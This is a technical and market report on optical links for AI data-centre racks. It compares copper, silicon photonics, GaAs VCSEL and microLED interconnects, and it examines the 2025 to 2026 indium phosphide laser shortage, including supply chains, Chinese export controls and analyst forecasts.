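Optics beside the chip take up much less room than pluggable modules. A typical pluggable module covers more than 2,000 square millimetres, and a Rubin GPU would need eight modules of 1.6 terabits per second for its NVLink traffic. Silicon photonic engines handle 0.5 to 1 terabit per second per square millimetre, so the optics for the same traffic would fit into a few dozen square millimetres.

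Copper has also lasted longer than many people expected. Nvidia's Kyber rack, which holds 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, uses copper internally, though many observers had predicted CPO. heise online's *Kyber Rack* describes how the computing boards plug into a fixed midplane, with the network switches on the other side. This eliminates thousands of cables and brings GPUs and switches closer together. Designers can also run cables above the circuit board instead of traces through it, or attach copper cables directly to the package, which avoids the board's loss altogether.

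Each of these measures gives a one-time gain. Once the rack is as compact as cooling allows and the signal no longer crosses the board, doubling the speed again still shortens the distance copper can cover. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia hasn't yet managed to raise its electrical lanes to 448 gigabits per second, which limits how much bandwidth the Feynman generation can offer. Even so, they expect copper to stay between the GPU and the switch in that generation, because CPO still costs more, is harder to make and may be less reliable.

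To replace copper inside the rack on energy alone, an optical link would have to use less than 5 pJ/bit from end to end. Nvidia's and Broadcom's engines use about 8 pJ/bit, but the figures for some other silicon photonics products are lower. Kohli and Teissier cite a total under 5 for the optical tiles of the startup Ayar Labs, and Lightmatter quotes 3.3 to 4.3 for Passage. Developers of VCSEL and microLED links also aim for less than 5, without an external laser or a temperature-controlled ring.

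## Gallium arsenide lasers for links inside the rack, 2025 and 2026

In AI computers, GaAs is most promising for links of about 30 centimetres to 30 metres, within a rack or between neighbouring racks. Copper reaches only a metre, and VCSELs made on GaAs easily cover the remaining distance. A VCSEL link needs no external laser or modulator, because varying the current through the laser encodes the data in its light. Several companies now want to put arrays of these lasers beside the processor.

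### Few fast lanes or many slow ones

Data leaves the core of a processor on hundreds of connections that run at about 4 gigabits per second each, according to Kohli and Teissier. Copper cables are too bulky for that many lanes, so a circuit at the chip's edge merges them into a few that run at 100 or 200 gigabits per second, a design called "fast and narrow". Fibre cores are thin and interfere little with one another, so optical links can also be "slow and wide", with hundreds of lanes at 4 to 64 gigabits per second. Nvidia's revised NVLink speed for a Rubin GPU is 3 TB/s counting both directions, or 12 terabits per second each way. That takes 60 lanes at 200 gigabits per second, 375 at 32 or 3,000 at 4.

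Faster links use more energy at several points. Kohli and Teissier put merging the connections at about 0.25 pJ/bit and switching to four signal levels at another 0.25 pJ/bit. Correcting for distortion in the copper adds 0.5 pJ/bit if the signal only has to reach the edge of the board, and more than 4 pJ/bit for a longer link.

Slower lanes need less correction because each symbol lasts longer. A 200-gigabit lane sends a new symbol every 9.4 picoseconds, so a little smearing pushes one symbol into the next, and a signal processor has to subtract the overlap. A 32-gigabit lane with two levels sends one every 31 picoseconds, so the same smearing causes little overlap.

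Two levels are also easier to tell apart than four. If the brightest and dimmest levels stay the same, four levels sit a third as far apart as two. A faster receiver also lets in more noise, which grows roughly with the square root of its bandwidth. For the same error rate, the signal on the 200-gigabit lane therefore has to be stronger by a factor of about

3 × √(106 / 32) ≈ 5.5

But that lane carries 6.25 times as many bits, so it needs almost the same amount of light per bit. Slow lanes save energy mainly by leaving out electronics, not by using weaker lasers.

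A lane can also be too slow to be energy-efficient, because a laser needs some current at any data rate. A VCSEL running on 0.5 milliamperes at about 2 volts draws 1 milliwatt, which is 0.03 pJ/bit at 32 gigabits per second and 0.25 pJ/bit at 4 gigabits per second.

### What VCSEL arrays have achieved, and what their makers expect

Kohli and Teissier conclude that VCSEL arrays are the best replacement for copper in scale-up networks. They have a commercial interest in that answer. Coherent's *Wide-and-Slow VCSEL Co-Packaged Optics* (2026), a post on the company's website, presents their paper as a white paper, and Coherent makes VCSELs. It has demonstrated an 850 nm array of its own with 32 lanes of 50 gigabits per second, as Semiconductor Today reported. The two do not seem to have inflated the energy use of their rivals, since their 8 pJ/bit for silicon-photonic CPO is well below the 12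 that Lightmatter's engineers give. But their lowest figures for VCSELs are estimates:

| VCSEL design | Speed per lane | Optical engine (pJ/bit) | Whole link (pJ/bit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four levels | 108 Gb/s | 0.9, measured | about 2, estimated |
| Two levels, same electronics | about 64 Gb/s | 1.54, measured | no figure |
| Two levels, new electronics | 32 Gb/s | under 0.5, estimated | about 0.75, estimated |
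| Two levels, no merging of lanes | 4 Gb/s | no figure | about 0.5, estimated |

An engine that Mondal and colleagues described in 2025 drew nearly the same power at two speeds. Multiplying energy per bit by speed gives 97 milliwatts per lane at 108 gigabits per second and 99 at 64. The electronics were designed for the faster signal, so the slower lane used more energy per bit. Slow lanes save energy only if engineers design new circuits for them.

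The estimate of 0.75 pJ/bit assumes such circuits. At that figure, the whole link would use 24 milliwatts per lane, a quarter of what the measured optical engine used by itself. Kohli and Teissier propose to reach this with VCSELs that have a bandwidth of 15 GHz at half a milliampere, very small detectors, and a separate lane for the clock signal, so that the receivers don't have to work out the timing from the data. They cite measurements of some of these parts but not of a complete link.

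At the more cautious figure of 2 pJ/bit, a Rubin GPU's scale-up traffic would take 48 watts, compared with 120 for copper, and a rack of 72 GPUs would save about 5 kilowatts. At 0.75 pJ/bit, the traffic would take 18 watts per GPU.

The density figure of 6.4 terabits per second per square millimetre is a calculation too. Lasers 50 µm apart fit 400 to a square millimetre, and at 32 gigabits per second each, they would carry 12.8 terabits per second. Kohli and Teissier halve this because the detectors need as much room as the lasers. At that density, the optics for a Rubin GPU's traffic would take up about 2 square millimetres, compared with a few dozen for silicon photonics. The driver circuits and the wires to the processor also need space, so a real engine would be larger.

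### Fibre, and the choice between 850 and 1060 nm

VCSELs usually feed wide-cored fibre, where light takes many paths. Makers quote a modal bandwidth for such fibre, and dividing it by the length gives the highest signal frequency the fibre can carry. At 200 gigabits per second per lane, Broadcom's *200G VCSEL Development* (2026) reports a clear signal over 30 m of standard fibre rated at 4,700 MHz·km and over 50 m of a special Corning fibre rated at 7,500 MHz·km. Both work out to about 150 GHz, so reach increased almost in proportion to modal bandwidth.

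Wavelength matters as well, because a laser emits a narrow band of colours and they travel at slightly different speeds. The spread in arrival time is

Δt ≈ D × L × Δλ

where L is the length, Δλ the width of the band and D the dispersion of the glass. D is roughly 100 picoseconds per nanometre per kilometre at 850 nm and about a third of that near 1060 nm. For a laser half a nanometre wide and 50 m of fibre, the spread is 2.5 picoseconds at 850 nm and less than 1 at 1060 nm. The difference is significant for a symbol of 9.4 picoseconds and minor for one of 31.

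Light at 1060 nm also passes through the GaAs wafer, so a maker can etch lenses into the back of the chip and solder the front directly onto the electronics. Lumentum, the main advocate of this wavelength, says its 1060 nm lasers run faster, last longer and tolerate heat better than ordinary 850 nm ones. It designed them to work above 150 °C, according to Converge Digest's *Lumentum showcases 1060nm VCSEL optical scale-up demo*. However, researchers have sent 25 gigabits per second without errors from an 850 nm VCSEL at 140 °C.

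Most installed fibre works best at 850 nm. Its refractive index falls gradually from the centre outwards, which evens out the travel times of the different paths, but the best profile depends on the wavelength. In *Early 1060 nm VCSEL data*, Lewis and Peters (2025) measured ordinary fibres with a 1060 nm laser for the committee drafting the 200-gigabit standard, and found a bandwidth of 24 GHz over 30 m of one type and 22 GHz over 50 m of another. A two-level lane at 32 gigabits per second needs about 16 GHz, so it would work over commercially available fibre. A 200-gigabit lane needs about 53 GHz and would require fibre made for 1060 nm.

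Slow-and-wide links need many fibre cores at either wavelength. With 375 lanes each way, a Rubin GPU would need 750, too many for ordinary one-core fibres. Kohli and Teissier would use custom fibres with many cores, and they expect the cost to match copper's only if these fibres become much cheaper. *Reconfigurable Free-Space Optical Interconnects* (2026) gives the targets for short links as under $0.10 per gigabit per second, under 1 pJ/bit and over 100 terabits per second for each processor. It proposes replacing the fibre with beams steered through the air by arrays of tiny mirrors.

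### Heat, wear and spare lasers

A VCSEL beside a processor is heated by both the processor and its own current. Broadcom's 200-gigabit laser runs on 9 milliamperes at 2.5 volts, or about 22 milliwatts, and emits just over 3 milliwatts of that as light. The rest heats a spot a few micrometres across. Higher temperature and higher current density both speed up wear, and a faster laser needs more current through a smaller device. In preliminary tests at 100 °C, Broadcom's engineers saw gradual dimming similar to that of the 100-gigabit generation. However, they projected the laser's life for 60 °C and suggested small electric coolers to hold that temperature. A laser for a slower lane, running on half a milliampere, hardly heats itself.

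Older VCSELs have a very good field record. Broadcom has shipped more than 100 million channels, which have run for a combined 5 trillion hours or more without a return traced to the laser. It quotes a failure rate below 0.1 per billion hours. That limit is cautious, because a rate of exactly 0.1 would have produced 500 failures. Some failures may have gone uncounted, though, since customers may throw away a dead module without sending it back. Those lasers mostly worked in pluggable modules, away from the processor.

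Kohli and Teissier give a failure rate for Coherent's 100-gigabit VCSELs of 0.03 per billion hours at 120 °C and 4 milliamperes, and 0.07 at 85 °C and 5 milliamperes. The higher rate at the lower temperature is odd, because 25% more current should not outweigh being 35 degrees cooler. The two figures may come from different designs or rest on very few failures.

They use a more pessimistic 0.2 for a complete lane, with its electronics. An engine with 512 lanes then has

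512 × 0.2 ≈ 100 failures per billion hours

Over five years, or 43,800 hours, about one engine in 220 would lose a lane. An engine with one spare lane fails only if two lanes fail. If lanes fail independently, the chance of that is about half the square of 1/220, or one in 100,000.

Kohli and Teissier are much more conservative, calculating that 10% spares, or about 51 lanes, would reduce the rate only to about 10. That would make sense if roughly a tenth of the faults affect parts that all the lanes share, such as the power supply or the fibre connector, which spare lasers cannot fix. A group of 1,152 Rubin GPUs with four such engines each would lose an engine about every three months at a rate of 100, and about every two and a half years at a rate of 10.

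Spares also make imperfect chips usable. If one laser in a thousand is defective when made, 40% of 512-laser arrays contain at least one, and without spares the factory would have to scrap those arrays.

A link can keep running when a lane fails if some extra lanes carry check bits, which the receiver uses to rebuild the missing data until a spare takes over. This works best when lanes fail independently, which is true of VCSELs but not of silicon microrings that share a waveguide.

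### Demonstrations of 2026

In October 2026 Lumentum, the chip company Astera Labs and the glassmaker Corning showed a rack-level system at a trade conference in San Jose. It uses 1060 nm VCSELs to carry PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between processors and other devices in a server. Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum, Astera Labs and Corning demo 1060nm VCSEL-based PCIe-over-optics* describes it as a proof of concept, meant to show several channels of 32 gigabits per second and an error-free fifth-generation PCIe link. Each lane of that generation also runs at 32 gigabits per second, so each laser can carry one electrical lane without a circuit to merge lanes. The companies gave no figure for energy per bit. Lumentum can draw on the factories that make its VCSELs for smartphone depth sensing, which have produced more than 10 billion emitters.

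The Austrian-German company ams OSRAM has packed 850 nm lasers closer together, at a 25 µm pitch, building on the arrays of tiny LEDs it makes for car headlamps. Semiconductor Today's *ams OSRAM unveils 850nm thin-film micro-VCSEL arrays for AI scale-up* reported error-free operation at 32 gigabits per second and about 0.25 pJ/bit. The energy figure probably covers only the transmitter, because the company is still developing the stack that adds detectors and receiver circuits. The company also saw no failures in more than 2,000 hours at raised temperature and current, which is encouraging, though the test lasted only about 12 weeks.

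PicoJool, a Californian start-up with about ten employees, sells lasers and leaves its customers to build the links. Its three chips each carry 1.6 terabits per second, one over 32 lanes of 50 gigabits, one over 16 lanes of 100 and one over 8 lanes of 200. The 200-gigabit version has a bandwidth above 37 GHz. The Taiwanese foundry WIN Semiconductors makes the chips on 150 mm GaAs wafers, which lets PicoJool avoid the shortage of InP lasers. In June 2026, Semiconductor Today's *PicoJool introduces 200G VCSELs for scale-up AI data centers* reported that the company planned samples for the third quarter and volume production for early 2027. By August the samples had been delayed to the fourth quarter, according to Stevenson (2026), who interviewed the founder, Al Yuen, for *VCSELs*. Yuen chose a wavelength of 980 nm because it makes the lasers more reliable than at 850 nm. He also thinks energy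 per bit should not be the top priority. He told Stevenson that large cloud companies now want fewer than one error in 10 billion bits, where one in a million used to be enough.

Broadcom has proposed a near-packaged optics design that nobody has built yet. Each 19 mm square engine would hold 32 VCSELs and 32 detectors running at 100 to 128 gigabits per second each, for a total of 3.2 to 4.1 terabits per second. Eighteen engines in three rows would line one side of the processor and carry up to 73.7 terabits per second. The longest electrical path would be 65 mm and lose about 7 decibels, which is low enough to do without a signal processor, a large part of the cost of a pluggable module. Broadcom expects the engine to use about 1 pJ/bit, similar to the 0.9 pJ/bit that Mondal and colleagues measured, so a complete link might use about 2 pJ/bit. A design on a circuit board has little choice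 but to use fast lanes, because board wires are too wide to fit hundreds of slow ones.

The research firm TrendForce expects several near-packaged VCSEL products to launch between 2027 and 2028, according to Semiconductor Today's *Six leading opto component makers bet on VCSEL near-packaged optics*. The six are Lumentum, Furukawa Electric, Coherent, Broadcom, ams OSRAM and HiSilicon. Lumentum and Furukawa have chosen 1060 nm, which costs more, and Coherent plans to add it to its 850 nm line. TrendForce thinks dispersion will limit further gains in the distance and speed of 850 nm links.

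### MicroLEDs

GaN microLEDs take the slow-and-wide idea further. They have no threshold current, so they can run at very low power, and each is only a few micrometres across. Benyahya, Gomez Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Mosaic*, describe a Microsoft prototype with 100 channels of 2 gigabits per second each. It sends the light through imaging fibre, the kind used in endoscopes, which has thousands of cores in a single fibre. The researchers say the design can reach 800 gigabits per second and 50 m.

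Microsoft argues for microLEDs on cost and reliability as much as on energy. Their visible light works well with cheap silicon detectors like those in a phone camera, and they are less sensitive to temperature than lasers. Paolo Costa, who leads the project, said in a talk that using lasers for so many channels "would just break the bank". This cost argument is stronger against the InP lasers in today's transceivers than against VCSELs, which phone makers already buy by the billion.

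Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure* acknowledges that an LED's wide beam is hard to get into a fibre and that its broad spectrum smears the signal. Kohli and Teissier put the spectrum's width at more than 20 nm and, citing Microsoft's research paper, say this limits a lane to 1.6 gigabits per second over 30 m. They also cite a loss of 3 decibels, or half the light, in 5 m of plastic fibre bundle at 420 nm. At that rate only a thousandth of the light would survive 50 m, so Microsoft's longest links must need clearer fibre or a longer wavelength.

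The start-up Avicena reports the lowest transmitter energy, 0.08 pJ/bit at 4 gigabits per second, in Compound Semiconductor's *Avicena announces tech for lowest-power optical interconnects*. This is a third of ams OSRAM's figure. But each LED draws only 0.32 milliwatts, and Kohli and Teissier cite an efficiency of 1.2% for an earlier Avicena device. VCSELs convert more than 20% of their power to light. At 1.2%, the new LED would emit about 4 microwatts, so the link could tolerate little loss in the fibre.

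In the table, most of the energy and speed figures are Kohli and Teissier's, and the lane counts follow from a Rubin GPU's 12 terabits per second:

| Light source | Speed per lane | Lanes each way | Optical engine (pJ/bit) | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast VCSEL | 108 Gb/s | 112 | 0.9, measured | about 100 m |
| Slow VCSEL | 32 Gb/s | 375 | under 0.5, estimated | about 100 m |
| Avicena microLED | 3.3 Gb/s | about 3,600 | about 1, measured without fibre | 10 m in its test kit |
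| Microsoft microLED | 1.6 Gb/s | 7,500 | 3.6 | 20 to 50 m |

Avicena began offering the test kit to selected customers in March 2026. It has 256 working channels and 64 spares, and carries 512 gigabits per second with fewer than one error in a billion bits. That still allows up to 512 errors a second, so a product would need some error correction.

Microsoft's product is closer to market. The company has worked with the chip designer MediaTek to fit the system into a standard pluggable transceiver, and it expects partners to sell it late in 2027. It forecasts about 50% less energy than ordinary laser cables, while the research paper gives "up to 68%". The two figures may cover different parts of the link. By Kohli and Teissier's figures, the module alone uses 64% less energy than a conventional pluggable, and the whole link, at 6.6 to 7 pJ/bit, uses about half as much. That is still more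 than copper's 5 pJ/bit, so this first version would allow longer links than copper but wouldn't save power inside the rack. MicroLEDs placed beside the processor could do better. TrendForce thinks microLEDs may have more long-term potential than VCSELs, but for now it rates VCSELs ahead on energy, ease of repair and supply.

### How large a role for GaAs

Market analysts do not yet expect these links to do much for the GaAs market. Yole Group's *Status of the Compound Semiconductor Industry 2026* (2026) describes GaAs as stable in radio chips and InP as the material rising with AI. In Semiconductor Today's *Compound semiconductor materials market growing at 14% CAGR* (2026), Yole forecasts growth of more than 18% a year for InP wafers through 2031. In *AI redefines the optical transceiver market*, Yole expects silicon photonics to become the dominant platform for transceivers.

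Stevenson suggests that VCSELs get little attention partly because the large makers earn good money from EMLs and silicon photonics, and so have little reason to promote VCSELs as a replacement. But Broadcom, Coherent and Lumentum are all on TrendForce's list, which suggests that they are at least preparing to move to VCSELs. Nvidia is the bigger obstacle, because it will probably keep copper between GPU and switch through its Feynman generation. Makers of the first VCSEL engines may have to find customers among companies that build their own AI processors.

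Yole could also be right about the wafers even if most links inside the rack use VCSELs, because the lasers are so small. TrendForce forecasts that VCSEL sales will grow 38% a year from 2025 to reach 650 million in 2031. If each laser took up a square of GaAs a quarter of a millimetre wide, they would all fit on about 2,300 wafers of 150 mm. The GaAs industry was already using the equivalent of at least 350,000 such wafers a year in 2005.

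## The shortage of indium phosphide, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, manufacturers could not make enough indium phosphide (InP) lasers for AI data centres, although one InP wafer can hold tens of thousands of them. The industry lacked large crystals with few defects, and factories able to turn them into working lasers. Raw materials were not the problem. A 6-inch (150 mm) wafer contains about 45 grams of indium, worth about $18 at the average 2025 US price in Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. The finished wafer sells for about $4,000.

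### From zinc refinery to transceiver

Indium is a by-product of zinc refining, so refiners can't raise output much unless they also process more zinc. China produced about 760 of the world's 1,100 tonnes of newly refined indium in 2025, or 69%. Most indium goes into transparent coatings for display screens. Phosphorus is plentiful, though crystal growers need it extremely pure.

| Step | Product | Leading firms |
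| --- | --- | --- |
| Refining | Indium metal, pure phosphorus | Chinese zinc refiners and Korea Zinc, for indium |
| Substrate | Polished InP wafers | Sumitomo Electric, AXT, JX Advanced Metals, Vital Materials |
| Epitaxy | Wafers with the laser's thin layers on top | Lumentum and Coherent for their own use; IQE, Landmark, IntelliEPI for others |
| Laser chip | EMLs and CW lasers | Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric |
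| Module | Transceivers and external laser sources | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent, Lumentum |

Lumentum and Coherent do much of the work from epitaxy onwards in their own factories, and together they make most of the world's high-speed lasers for data centres. Smaller firms are more exposed to the shortage. Liu reported in *Nvidia signals optical future, but materials shortages stand in the way* that IntelliEPI, a Taiwanese epitaxy company, lost some of its InP output in late 2025 because it could not get enough substrates. Some of its customers began buying wafers themselves and sending them to IntelliEPI for epitaxy. Their share reached nearly 20% by the end of the year, and IntelliEPI thought it could pass 30% in 2026.

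### Fragile crystals and repeated growth

To make a crystal, a factory melts InP in a crucible and cools it slowly from one end, so that the atoms line up with a small seed crystal. InP melts at about 1,060 °C, and the furnace needs about 27 atmospheres of pressure to keep phosphorus from escaping the melt. (Liu's figure of 3 atmospheres looks like a slip.) Molten GaAs needs only about one atmosphere. Hot InP is also mechanically weak. If the middle of the crystal cools more slowly than the edge, the stress creates dislocations, and a wider crystal is harder to cool evenly. This is the main reason 80% of lasers still start on wafers of 4 inches or less, sizes that silicon factories outgrew decades ago.

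An EML needs several rounds of epitaxy because its laser and modulator require different layers side by side. The factory grows the laser's layers, etches them away where the modulator will go, and grows the modulator's layers there. Further rounds cover the laser's grating and surround the light-emitting strip with InP that blocks stray current. Any oxide or dirt left on the etched surface can cause defects. If each of four rounds leaves 90% of the chips usable, 66% are usable after all four, compared with 81% if each round leaves 95% usable.

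Testing adds more time. Unlike a VCSEL, an edge-emitting laser usually has no mirrors until the factory cuts the wafer into bars, so most tests have to wait until then. Technicians then coat the ends and run the lasers at high temperature to find weak ones. A new design or production line also has to pass life tests that commonly last 2,000 to 5,000 hours (about three to seven months). Liu reported that certification in Japan can take up to 18 months.

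### What a larger wafer is worth

The area of a wafer grows with the square of its diameter, so moving from 4 inches to 6 gives (6/4)² = 2.25 times the surface. The number of extra lasers depends on the yield, the share of chips that work. For illustration, take a laser chip of 0.25 by 0.5 mm and a 4-inch line with a yield of 60%:

| Wafer | Chips | Yield | Working lasers | Compared with 4-inch |
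| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-inch | 63,000 | 60% | 38,000 | 1 |
| 6-inch | 141,000 | 60% | 85,000 | 2.25 |
| 6-inch | 141,000 | 40% | 57,000 | 1.5 |
| 6-inch | 141,000 | 27% | 38,000 | 1 |

A 6-inch line whose yield fell below 27% would therefore produce fewer lasers per wafer than the old one.

Coherent appears to have overcome this problem. Its chief executive, Jim Anderson, told investors that switching from 3-inch to 6-inch wafers had more than quadrupled the number of devices per wafer and cut the cost of each device by over half, and that yields were higher. A 6-inch wafer has four times the area of a 3-inch one, so the increase in devices is consistent with yields at least as good. Together, the device and cost figures imply that a 6-inch wafer costs no more than about twice as much to process. These are the company's own figures, but its output has grown as it said it would.

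The price of the substrate matters little by comparison. Compound Semiconductor reported that 6-inch wafers cost about 70% more in 2026 than in 2024. Even so, a $4,000 wafer that yields 85,000 lasers adds less than 5 cents to the cost of each laser. Laser makers would pay more for wafers if that got them more good ones.

### Sold out

The two big laser makers, Coherent and Lumentum, both reported the shortage in November 2025. Coherent said a lack of InP lasers had held back its data-centre growth, according to AllMind's *COHR Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. In AllMind's *LITE Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Lumentum said its InP factory was fully allocated, but that better yields and faster processing would let it make about 40% more units over the next few quarters. TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) estimated that demand exceeded Lumentum's laser capacity by about 30% in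 2025, which forced the company to ration lasers among its main customers.

Output then grew quickly, but the gap widened. In May 2026 Lumentum put its shortfall in EMLs at more than 30%, up from 25 to 30% a quarter earlier, even though it expected to increase supply by half over the year. In July its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, told a conference in Paris that the company was shipping over 30% less than customers wanted. The TechInsights estimate of demand 30% above capacity implies a slightly smaller gap, with shipments 23% below demand.

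A supplier whose output is 30% below demand has to grow much faster than its market to catch up. If output rises by 50% a year, the gap closes within two years only if demand grows by less than about 25% a year. If output doubles every year, demand can grow by up to 67% a year and the gap still closes in two years.

Nvidia tried to speed up the expansion of supply in March 2026 by investing $2 billion in each of Lumentum and Coherent. It also made purchase commitments and secured access to future capacity. The agreements are not exclusive, so Nvidia can move orders from one company to the other (Ehsan, 2026, *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter*). Coherent spent $776 million on equipment and buildings in its latest quarter, up from $104 million a year earlier. Nvidia's $2 billion would cover less than eight months of spending at that rate.

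The latest quarterly results, from early November 2026, show no relief:

| | Lumentum | Coherent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly revenue | $1.26 billion, up 136.5% in a year | $2.37 billion, up 50% |
| State of orders | capacity effectively sold out | 2027 almost fully booked |
| Newest large contract | over $5 billion, for near- or co-packaged optics | about $20 billion over five years, with an unnamed AI company |

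The Lumentum figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) and the Coherent figures from Ehsan. Revenue is an imperfect measure of laser output, since both companies sell many other products and Lumentum's margins have risen. Coherent's in-house InP capacity doubled in a year, and the company expects it to more than double again by the end of 2027. But revenue from its $20 billion contract will not start growing until early 2028.

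Hurlston, Lumentum's CEO, has given the gloomiest account. 张, in *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年，部分产品需求缺口达70%*, reported in October that Lumentum was sold out until early 2029. It expected to fall about 70% short of demand for some products until 2027, and 30% short for others until 2028. Lumentum had increased capacity 12-fold in two years at its plant near Tokyo, but Hurlston said that new capacity takes three to five years to build.

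Lumentum's share price benefits from talk of a shortage, and customers who fear running out may order the same lasers from several suppliers, which inflates demand. The research firm LightCounting predicted in April that transceiver shortages would end by late 2026, which now looks wrong, at least for lasers. Coherent sees no clear risk of oversupply up to 2028, according to Caixin's *Coherent数据中心业务营收增79% 预计光模块需求持续增长* (2026). Binding contracts are better evidence than company forecasts, because customers can't easily cancel them.

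Buyers have also started to pay for control of the factories. In November, Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn* reported that Marvell, which designs data-centre chips, had agreed to buy Lumentum with Marvell shares. The price is about 38 times Lumentum's revenue of $3.0 billion for the year to June (Semiconductor Today, *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*). Marvell listed InP manufacturing among its reasons. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2028, so it will not add any lasers during the worst of the shortage.

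### Licences for indium phosphide, a suspended ban on gallium

Chinese export controls have made substrates harder to get. In February 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce began to require a licence for every export of InP. The rule also covers trimethylindium and triethylindium, which many epitaxy machines use as their source of indium. The American company AXT grows its crystals in China through its subsidiary Tongmei, which could not resume shipping InP wafers abroad until it received permits in June and August 2025. The ministry has kept the rule, and delays in approval still reduce the supply.

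Since August 2023 China's commerce ministry has required licences for exports of gallium and its compounds, including GaAs, to any country. In December 2024 it added a near-total ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The ban did not cover InP. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that the ministry had suspended the ban in November 2025 for a year. On 24 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027.

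The suspension leaves the licensing rules in place. The ministry still forbids exports to US military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said the suspension now ends at about the same time as the US-China trade truce. American buyers of gallium therefore have no assurance beyond January.

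China refines nearly all of the world's new gallium, so GaAs looks more exposed to China than InP does, but lasers need very little gallium. A 6-inch GaAs wafer contains about 30 grams of it, so the roughly 2,300 wafers needed for the 650 million VCSELs that TrendForce forecasts for 2031 would contain about 70 kilograms. Crystal growers need more than ends up in the wafers, but a laser maker could still stockpile several years' supply. Sumitomo Electric in Japan and Freiberger in Germany also make GaAs wafers outside China. A renewed Chinese ban on gallium exports would hurt the makers of radio chips more, since they use far more GaAs.

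### Two forecasts from one report

Analysts at Yole Group forecast in Compound Semiconductor's *A seismic shift in the supply chain*, published on 4 December 2026, that sales of InP and GaAs chips for AI optics will grow from $2.3 billion in 2025 to about $30 billion in 2031. They expect 74% of the 2031 total, or $22.1 billion, to come from scale-up links, which bring in almost nothing today. Five weeks earlier, Yole's figure for 2031 had been $43.5 billion. Multiplying out the shares in the two articles shows where the change came from:

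| 2031 sales, in billions of dollars | October | December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale-up chips | 36.1 | 22.1 |
| All other AI optics chips | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Total chips | 43.5 | 29.9 |
| InP substrates | 1.25 | 1.09 |

Both forecasts come from the same Yole report and start from the same 2025 figure. The December article cites the October release under a title with the figure $30 billion, so Yole seems to have corrected the release after publishing it. It has not explained why. The whole cut is in InP devices for scale-up. The substrate forecast fell by only 13% and the chip forecast by 31%, so Yole may now expect lower prices per laser as well as fewer lasers.

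The scale-up figure is uncertain because it depends on when computer makers replace copper inside the rack, which Nvidia seems in no hurry to do. 鲍 reported in *Lumentum电话会：CEO称“超大功率激光器需求正远超产能”，“NPO机会完全是增量* that Lumentum expects demand for its highest-power CPO lasers to take off in the second half of 2027, with large deployments in 2028. The research firm Omdia expects shipments of more than 20 million AI accelerators a year by 2028. If 20 million shipped in 2031, $22.1 billion would buy about $1,100 of laser chips for each. That seems affordable for processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars, but if half of them still used copper, the others would each need about $2,200 of laser chips.

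Yole expects substrate supply to take two to three years to catch up with demand. AXT is doubling its capacity in 2026 and again in 2027, and Sumitomo Electric plans to triple its output between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2028. JX Advanced Metals will spend up to $755 million to grow seven- to tenfold, and Vital Materials plans to add 3 million substrates a year by 2029. Nominal capacity is already about twice demand, and Yole finds a shortage only after subtracting rejected wafers, shipments delayed by export licences and wafers reserved under long-term contracts.

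Reserved wafers still become lasers, so they meet part of the demand even though other buyers can't have them. If Yole left that part in its demand figure, it overstated the shortage for the industry as a whole. A small laser maker without a contract faces a shortage either way.

### Ways out

Larger wafers are the most certain way to increase supply, because Coherent already makes EMLs, CW lasers and photodiodes on 6-inch InP. Lumentum's 4- and 6-inch factory in North Carolina should not ramp up until around 2028, and the Dutch company SMART Photonics aims to have its 6-inch pilot line fully working that same year. Yole expects 6-inch wafers to rise from 36% of the value of InP substrates today to 93% in 2031. If Coherent's growth plans are typical, supply could grow faster than the 53% a year that Yole forecasts for chip sales, which would end the shortage.

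Designers can also use fewer lasers. Co-packaged switches share each external CW laser among many lanes, which is the basis of Nvidia's claim that they need a quarter as many lasers as pluggable modules. But each laser must be much more powerful, and Tom's Hardware describes these lasers as harder to make than EMLs. The saving is also per port, and the number of ports is growing very quickly.

Photon Bridge, a Dutch start-up, takes the opposite approach and combines the light of several weaker lasers. Compound Semiconductor's *Photon Bridge raises €10M to tackle AI’s laser bottleneck* explains that lasers with a lower power density tolerate manufacturing defects better. Smaller chips would help too. If defects are scattered at random, the share of chips without one is

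yield = exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the chip. With half a defect per square millimetre, 61% of 1 mm² chips would have none, compared with 88% of chips a quarter of that size. The factory could throw away the bad small chips and combine the good ones, which would get about 45% more laser area out of the same wafer.

Photon Bridge aims for up to 40 milliwatts per wavelength in each fibre, enough for two lanes at the 14 milliwatts per lane in Hewlett Packard's link budget. Several InP foundries could make its lasers, which would spread production beyond the two big suppliers. But the company raised only €10 million in its latest round, and it plans first samples in 2027 and volume production from 2028. Quantum-dot lasers grown on silicon would need no InP wafer, but they are further from production because their lifetimes are short.

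GaAs wafers are easier to get than InP wafers. Yole calls GaAs supply "structurally more open", since many factories already grow laser layers on 6-inch GaAs, and the British company IQE has demonstrated 8-inch VCSEL wafers. Yole expects GaAs to remain a stable niche in AI optics, though it says VCSEL links could take some business from co-packaged silicon photonics. That would matter a great deal for Yole's forecast, because VCSELs compete for the short scale-up links that make up 74% of its 2031 total.

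Data centres can't replace the InP lasers in shortest supply with GaAs ones. Those lasers feed links of up to 2 km at 1310 nm. GaAs VCSELs emitting at 850 nm can't reach that far, and the links' fibre and modulators don't work at that wavelength. GaAs can relieve the shortage only in new, short links that would otherwise use InP.

Lasers can run short even when wafers are plentiful. Pump lasers, which power the amplifiers in long fibre links, mostly emit at 980 nm and are made on GaAs. In May, Lumentum's shortage of pump lasers was worse than its shortage of EMLs, and by August it had sold out of pump lasers, although its shipments of them had grown by more than 80% in a year.

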